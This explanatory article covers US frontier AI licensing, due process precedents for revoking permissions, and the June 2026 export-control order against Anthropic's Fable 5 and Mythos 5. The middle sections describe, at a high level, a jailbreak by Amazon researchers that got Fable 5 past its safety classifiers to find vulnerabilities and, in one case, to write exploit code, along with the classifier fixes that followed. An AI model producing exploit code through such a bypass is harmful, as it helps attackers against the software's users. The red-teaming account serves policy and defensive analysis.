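# Licensing frontier AI and revoking access on the strength of third-party reports

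## Licences, revocation and third-party reports: basic terms and legal rules

Frontier AI licensing requires a company to get official permission to train, release or use a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a deployer is a company or public body that uses someone else's model in its products or work. An authority that can grant permission can usually withdraw it. Suspension is a temporary withdrawal while the authority checks facts or the company corrects a fault, and revocation is a withdrawal with no fixed end.

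An authority often acts on a third-party report, which is information from someone who is neither the company in question nor the authority itself. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models from the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a report from Amazon. Such cases raise the questions of how much the report should count as evidence and what procedures keep an authority from shutting a company out arbitrarily. Courts worked on both questions long before AI, mostly in disputes over more ordinary permissions.

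### Licences, registrations, certificates and designations

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. An authority grants it on conditions and can withdraw it, as with a driving licence. Registration only puts a person or thing on an official record. Registering a car, for example, lets the police trace it but involves no assessment of anyone's driving. Certification is a statement by a competent body that something meets a standard, such as the organic label on milk. A farmer may still sell milk without the label. Designation is an official listing of someone as a risk. A traveller on a no-fly list cannot board even with a valid passport and a paid ticket, and a designated company loses access to markets or contracts.

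The name of a legal instrument is an unreliable guide to how it works. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US law might constrain dangerous AI, compare AI approval with the type certificate that the Federal Aviation Administration issues for an aircraft's design. This certificate works much like a licence. They also discuss the United States Munitions List, on which the president designates items as defence articles. The list included encryption software, and this designation subjected a researcher named Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, to a licensing requirement.

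The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". Its rules on withdrawing a licence would therefore still apply if a future AI law called its permission a charter or a registration.

De facto licensing, where no law requires permission but companies in practice wait for the government's consent, is harder to classify. There may be no document to revoke, and so no obvious moment when a company's procedural rights begin.

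### Three things to lose

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a government could license each stage. Under the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith wants the early stages covered because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster before anyone applied to release it.

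The effect of revocation depends on which permission is withdrawn. If a developer loses the right to release a model, every deployer loses the model too, including those that did nothing wrong. If the developer loses only the right to train, its existing models can stay in service, but its next one is delayed. Some developers publish their models in full, as Smith notes of Meta's Llama series, so anyone can download and modify the files. Ordering the developer to withdraw such a model does not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

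A deployer's right to use a model is narrower. A bank or ministry that loses this right must find a substitute, which may be easy or may mean rebuilding a year's work. The developer keeps its other customers.

Revoking access to computing power is the least targeted of the three. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut them off without anyone having examined their models. A developer without chips can't train new models or run the ones it has already sold to the public.

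### Who reports, and why

A competitor can test a rival's released model as any customer can, and has staff who know where to look. It cannot see the rival's internal safeguards or how often a fault affects real users. If the authority acts, the competitor may gain some of the rival's users, and it has no reason to mention it if its own model fails the same test. A single company can also be supplier, customer and rival at once. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Amazon offers AI models through its Bedrock service and develops its own Nova models.

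Users see a model work on real tasks for months, in conditions that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But each user sees only a small part of the model's overall use, and may mistake an error in their own set-up for a defect in the model. A user may also want a repair, a refund or someone else to blame.

An informant, or whistleblower, is someone with inside knowledge, usually an employee, who reports it to an authority. Informants can know about failed tests and overruled warnings that no outsider could find. They may want to prevent harm, get revenge or collect a reward where the law offers one. Their willingness to risk their jobs is some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere employee can still misread a test result from another team.

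An auditor can examine whatever a contract or statute gives access to, such as documents, staff and perhaps the model before release. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. If the authority pays instead, that reason disappears, and a cautious auditor may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger.

A report can be true even if the reporter has an interest in the outcome. The reporter's motive matters a great deal when the authority has to take the reporter's word, but it hardly matters when the authority can check the claim itself, as when a competitor supplies a test that can be repeated in an afternoon.

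### Due process and the three-factor test

Procedural due process is the government's duty under the US Constitution to give notice and a fair chance to respond when it takes away a protected interest. The Fifth Amendment imposes this duty on the federal government and the Fourteenth on the states. Most disputes concern timing. A company wants notice and a chance to respond before the measure takes effect. This is called prior notice and hearing, or pre-deprivation process in US courts. The government would often rather act first and hear the company afterwards.

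The governing test comes from a dispute over disability benefits. A state agency reviewed the case of a man named Eldridge, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it proposed to end his payments. He replied by letter, and the agency ended them. He could get a full evidentiary hearing only later. Lower courts held that the hearing had to come first, and the Supreme Court reversed them. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the Court what a judge must weigh:

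- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the additional safeguard.

This is close to a cost-benefit calculation, though judges do not assign numbers. An extra safeguard is due if the total harm from the errors it would prevent outweighs the burden on the government and the public, including delay. Before Eldridge lost anything, the agency had given him its reasons and a chance to see his file and answer in writing. The decision therefore supports postponing a full hearing, but it does little to justify acting without warning.

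The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a driving licence in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). Love, an Illinois truck driver, had already had his licence suspended twice when he was convicted of speeding three times within a year. Under state rules, a third suspension within ten years meant revocation. He received the revocation notice on 3 June 1975, and it took effect on 6 June. He could have a full hearing only after losing the licence.

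The Court ruled for Illinois. It accepted that getting a licence back later would not fully make up for the weeks a driver had been off the road. But it thought a licence less vital than payments a person depends on for subsistence, and Illinois offered restricted permits for hardship and for commercial driving. The risk of error was small because revocation followed almost automatically from convictions, and Love, who had been entitled to a court hearing on each of his, did not dispute them. At a hearing before revocation, he could only have asked for leniency. The government had an interest in administrative efficiency and a much stronger one in promptly removing dangerous drivers from the road.

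The result can be the opposite when the measure has a different purpose. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Court had required Georgia to hold a hearing before taking a driver's licence after an accident. The Georgia law served only to secure money for possible damages claims, so a short delay for a hearing endangered nobody.

Love's case rested on court records. *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) is closer to the problem of third-party reports because the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a suspension based on one police officer's account. Under Massachusetts law, a driver who refused a breath test after a drink-driving arrest lost his licence for 90 days as soon as the registrar received the police report. Montrym refused the test, talked to a lawyer, and asked for the test about twenty minutes after refusing it, but the police declined. A state court dismissed the drink-driving charge, but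 the registrar suspended his licence anyway because the law left no discretion.

The majority gave reasons for trusting a police officer's report. The officer is a trained observer, knows first-hand whether the driver refused, faces civil liability for an unlawful arrest and commits a crime by lying in the report. A second officer had to witness the refusal. Montrym could also have had an immediate hearing by going to one of the registrar's offices. Where review is available that quickly, the Court required only a "reasonably reliable basis" for believing the facts before the state acts. A standard of proof is how probable a fact must be before the authority may act on it, and this one is low. Four years later, in *Illinois v. Batchelder* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an officer's sworn statement to omit the specific evidence behind his belief that a driver was drunk, because in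 Illinois the driver could have a hearing before losing the licence. A report can therefore be less detailed when the driver or company it concerns has a chance to answer it first.

AI cases do not fit these precedents neatly. Whether a model can help an attacker break into a hospital network is a contested technical judgement, unlike a count of speeding convictions, and a competitor's memorandum does not ordinarily come with a second witness and a threat of prosecution. Those differences favour a hearing first. But waiting may also allow far more harm than one bad driver can do, which favours speed. The test has no rule for weighing these considerations against each other, and the litigation over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has since shown how much is left to judgement.

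Due process protects only "liberty" and "property" interests, and an issued driving licence qualifies as one. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk to an AI approval system negligible, but advise lawmakers to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Their assessment of the risk is plausible for a company still waiting for its first approval, but harder to reconcile with *Bell* and *Dixon* once a developer holds a licence and has built a business on it.

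### Written notice and a chance to comply

Congress has added a rule for federal licences in section 558(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. Before an agency opens proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the step, and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". The word "achieve" matters most to a developer, because it means a company that did break a condition can keep its licence by correcting the fault in time.

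The section makes exceptions for wilfulness and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The word "interest" is very broad, and an agency that fears a dangerous model can nearly always invoke safety. Some agencies have slightly limited their own use of these exceptions. *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of ATF, the federal bureau that regulates firearms and explosives, allows the responsible official to skip the notice only by alleging wilful violations or a public interest "with supporting reasons". The exceptions remove the statutory warning and the chance to put things right, but the constitutional duty remains, so the three-factor test still applies. But a court may excuse a missing notice as harmless error, meaning a procedural fault that would not have changed the outcome.

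Two neighbouring provisions also bear on AI. Section 558(b) allows an agency to impose a sanction only within the powers that Congress has given it, and the statutory definition of a sanction covers any prohibition or restriction on a person's freedom. A company under de facto licensing has no licence to defend, but it could still ask which law authorised the order against it. Section 557(d) bars interested outsiders from lobbying the decision-makers in a formal hearing off the record about the merits, and an official who receives such a message must put it on the public record. But the ban normally starts only when the agency announces the hearing, or earlier if the outsider already knows that one is coming, so the tip that prompts the case will usually have arrived before the ban applies.

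### Why the rules do not bind companies

In *Mathews*, Powell described due process as a constraint on "governmental decisions". The Administrative Procedure Act is narrower, because it covers only federal authorities; a state agency is bound by the Fourteenth Amendment and its own state's law. Neither due process nor the Act applies when a developer cuts off a deployer or a cloud company drops a developer. The customer has to rely on its contract and on general law, such as competition rules.

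The usual justification for holding governments to stricter rules than companies is that a government can forbid an activity everywhere, whereas a customer refused by one company can go to another. That argument is weaker when only a few suppliers offer comparable models. It also doesn't cover cases where an official pressures a company to cut off a customer. US courts can treat a private decision as the government's own if officials coerced it, but the customer has to prove the coercion, which may be difficult if it took place in a phone call.

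### The position in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a licence to train, release or use a frontier model, although senators were already calling for one in 2023. In late November 2026, Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, described federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the bills in Congress as not yet law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, was still in committee, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that includes a power to block releases. Anthropic has circulated a bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, as *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains. The proposal closest to a true licence, Representative Pramila Jayapal's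 National AI Charter Act, is a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that the states may move faster. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. As Tam describes them, none of these state requirements makes developers get permission before a release. Federal export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips abroad,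 and the European Union has its own power to restrict or withdraw a model.

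## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No US statute requires a licence for a frontier model, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed government permission before any foreign national could use either model. Less than five hours later, it had switched both off for everyone. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

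Anthropic's public statements and one user's log establish when the main events of that Friday evening happened. Most of what is known about the phone calls and meetings comes from officials and people close to the companies who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts conflict in places.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

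Some officials distrusted Anthropic before the launch, partly because of its dispute with the Pentagon and partly because of how it had shared an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of the episode. The White House says it threatened export controls, while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The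 administration therefore already had export controls in mind when it received Amazon's report, and it is unclear whether the report alone would have been enough to prompt the order.

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody objected. Anthropic itself claims it had explicit approval.

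On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned it during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' sources said only that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. The difference matters a little because a request for feedback would mean that the government was already looking for problems.

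At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that Amazon wasn't alone. Neither outlet named the other companies or described what those companies had found. The companies may have run their own tests or only repeated what they had heard about Amazon's, so their calls can't count as independent confirmation.

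On Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss a response. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials asked to speak with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, around noon and were on the phone with him within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

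Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. A senior White House official recalled Bessent telling Amodei that this refusal was a "bad decision", and described export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging". A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had not begged or even asked, but had only given the deadline. Both may be describing the same calls, since a request to withdraw a product voluntarily within 90 minutes is hard to distinguish from an order. The deadline expired at 2:30 p.m. if counted from 1 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived.

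Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). That evening the programmer Simon Willison, who still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m., ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The last answer came at 9:57 p.m. and the first error at 9:59, according to the log he published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

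### How a rule about foreign nationals stopped service to everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Exporters can normally look up their product in published lists and rules, but a requirement imposed by letter applies at once and without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

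After the letter arrived, Anthropic could not legally give the covered users access without approval, which is a licence requirement in the ordinary sense. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Unlike Love and Montrym, who lost driving licences they already held, Anthropic had no licence, because nobody had needed one before the letter. Section 558(c) requires that a licence holder get a warning and a chance to comply, so it offers little to a company without a licence.

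Under export control law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a visiting student in Boston and any Anthropic engineer who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests are sent automatically by other companies' software, with no person logging in. Anthropic blocked everyone because a wrong guess about even one user could have been a violation.

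Lutnick may have intended the order to take the models offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official says that Amodei called Lutnick back that night, after reading the letter and realising that he would have to take them offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The order's terms did not cover Americans using Fable 5 within the United States, even criminals. If the official is right, the department used a rule about foreigners to remove a product from the American market, which export law does not reach directly.

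Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to "military-intelligence" users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

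It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

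One argument for the government is that access gradually gives the technology away, because someone can train a new model on large numbers of answers from an existing one, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that BIS exempts compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Before the letter became public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offered another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that dangerous answers might themselves be controlled technology, because they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter covers the models themselves, not any particular kind of answer. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

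Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Due process does not bind Anthropic, so Legion had to show that the government was responsible for its loss of access. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and only obeyed a command backed by penalties. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, leaving little for the court to vacate.

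Anthropic faced a written requirement, but other developers could only guess what applied to them. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI soon held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls this "a licensing system in disguise". He also opposes formal pre-approval, but argues that a regulator created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

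Anthropic objected to the procedure and the evidence, but did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a release. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay in favour of a power to block models that third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Amazon's report and what it was worth

Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud and competes with them. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, supplies much of its computing power and was one of the first companies to get Mythos for defensive work. Amazon might have welcomed the disappearance of a rival model like Fable 5, but its investment gave it strong reason to avoid a crisis at Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion and had just filed to sell shares to the public. Because these interests conflict, Amazon's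 position is little evidence of whether the report was right.

Jassy's warning was also broader than the order that followed. According to Herrera and Nolan, he told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Whether he expected export controls is unknown. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Anthropic later confirmed publicly that Amazon's researchers had written the report.

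The researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. These results came from a test, and Anthropic said it had received no disclosure of a jailbreak that led to harm.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June the company had tested this in more detail, and several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. The company also distinguished this bypass from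 a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She denies in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour was a bypass. She argues that the model did what defenders need it to do, and that removing the ability would make it worse at defence. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the report. Her opinion matters because she was, as far as she knew, the only outside expert to have read the report, but Anthropic had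 chosen her and she was campaigning against the order. Other security researchers signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account they had not seen the report.

The administration took a much graver view. David Sacks, its former AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks is one of the few people on the government's side to have given a detailed account under his own name, but his account is second-hand. In the opening of his post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he says it is what he believes to be true after talking to people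 inside and outside government.

Officials also claim to have checked the report. A White House official told Politico that officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". In July a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. That account doesn't make clear whether the tests came before or after the order. Both officials are anonymous, and neither account includes any results. A serious check by the NSA would be the strongest reason to trust the report, but the few hours between Thursday night and Friday afternoon left little time for one.

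Part of the disagreement is about what the report showed. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had done with what other models could do, and by that comparison the finding looks weak. Anthropic's retest is the best public evidence for this. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test. An administration official said that other models were no threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That bar is what the model could do without safeguards, and Amazon's researchers had unlocked far less.

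The administration's better argument is that any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, even if the first output it produces is harmless, because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic had itself called too dangerous for general release. Anthropic answers that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and that the bypass worked only on requests within this safety margin. That is plausible, though it assumes that a minor bypass is poor evidence that a serious one is near. Based on public information, the report justified demanding an urgent repair more clearly than it justified withdrawing the model worldwide.

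### How access came back

Talks began on Saturday 13 June. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer of Anthropic, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief. Three senior technical staff went to Washington. Herrera and Nolan reported that the two sides were at an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is currently impossible for any model.

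The US official who spoke to Axios in July gave the fullest government account of what happened next. According to the official, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, told it that the changes weren't good enough. The heads of the various agencies gradually gave their approval after further fixes.

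Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length, left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For the next four days the arrangement was close to a conventional licence, because it named who could have access and the government could withdraw it.

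On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote on X that he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

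Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is odd if the old ones had justified a shutdown. But CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic. Moussouris had warned that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was partly right, because although Anthropic did block the technique, it admits that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published in a newsletter that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reported that some users complained within days that the restored model was worse.

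The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four, some of which continue earlier work:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
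- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic's commitments are not legally licence conditions, because Lutnick dropped the licence requirement and never granted a general licence he could attach them to. If Anthropic breaks a commitment, the government has no licence to revoke, but it can send another letter.

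Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work it needs and the easier it is to find. No such scale existed on 12 June, so Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to settle whether Amazon's finding was serious.

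### What Anthropic was told, and when

The company's own statements and the anonymous accounts give this sequence:

- **Before Friday 12 June.** Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government gave no sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat, according to their source familiar with Anthropic.
- **Friday, 1 p.m.** Officials set the 90-minute deadline and cited a "national security threat", but gave no details of it. This is the version of Anthropic's source; Sacks says that officials explained the jailbreak and asked for a fix.
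- **Friday afternoon.** Officials gave verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. By that night they had supplied nothing in writing about it, Anthropic says.
- **Friday, 5:21 p.m.** Lutnick's letter set out the licence requirement, the legal provisions and the penalties. It contained no specific details of the security concern.
- **Friday night.** Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but the government had not confirmed this.
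- **The following two weeks.** CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes were insufficient. No public standard existed for what would be sufficient.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about these gaps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concerns, and whether Anthropic had received the facts behind them and a chance to remedy the problem. They also asked what criteria had to be met to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. They requested answers by 26 June.

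Anthropic may not have known all the grounds for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would help explain why Commerce chose a provision on foreign military intelligence and why Lutnick later wrote of diversion risks. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access during their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, then while Amodei was answering Amazon's report on Friday afternoon, officials were also acting on an allegation he had no chance to answer.

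## The White House review of frontier models before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, but refusing looked riskier after the shutdown of Fable 5.

### How the review is meant to work

Section 3 of the order, which appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, led the work. The review has four steps:

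1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
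4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, so the public may wait longer. In May, Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

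Under section 3(c), none of this can "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from basing a licence requirement on section 3. Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, so Lutnick could impose a licence requirement under export control law ten days later without breaching the order.

The order also has no final step where the government approves or refuses a release. Officials may examine the model and help choose its first users, and then the developer decides whether to release it.

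### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown. Instead, it launched a limited preview that day for a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes both statements. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

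It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by federal officials.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence of de facto licensing than Fable 5 because OpenAI waited without any known legal duty to do so, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order. The framework for the voluntary review did not exist yet either. Conner thinks OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, but Altman's obvious disappointment makes it easy to believe. Altman did not explain why the government made the request, so officials may have had a worrying test result, a report from another company or only a general concern.

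### A framework that companies have to remember

A White House official told the news site Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August, staff presented it to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the companies could not scan or photograph the document and have since relied largely on memory. Axios' sources said that industry had earlier seen a draft and sent back corrections, but Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

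The framework's contents are publicly known only from people briefed at the White House, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the government in effect assumes developers will know when they are making a frontier model. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a log of everyone who uses it. Officials from several offices take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more informative but leaves less time to fix any problems the tests find.

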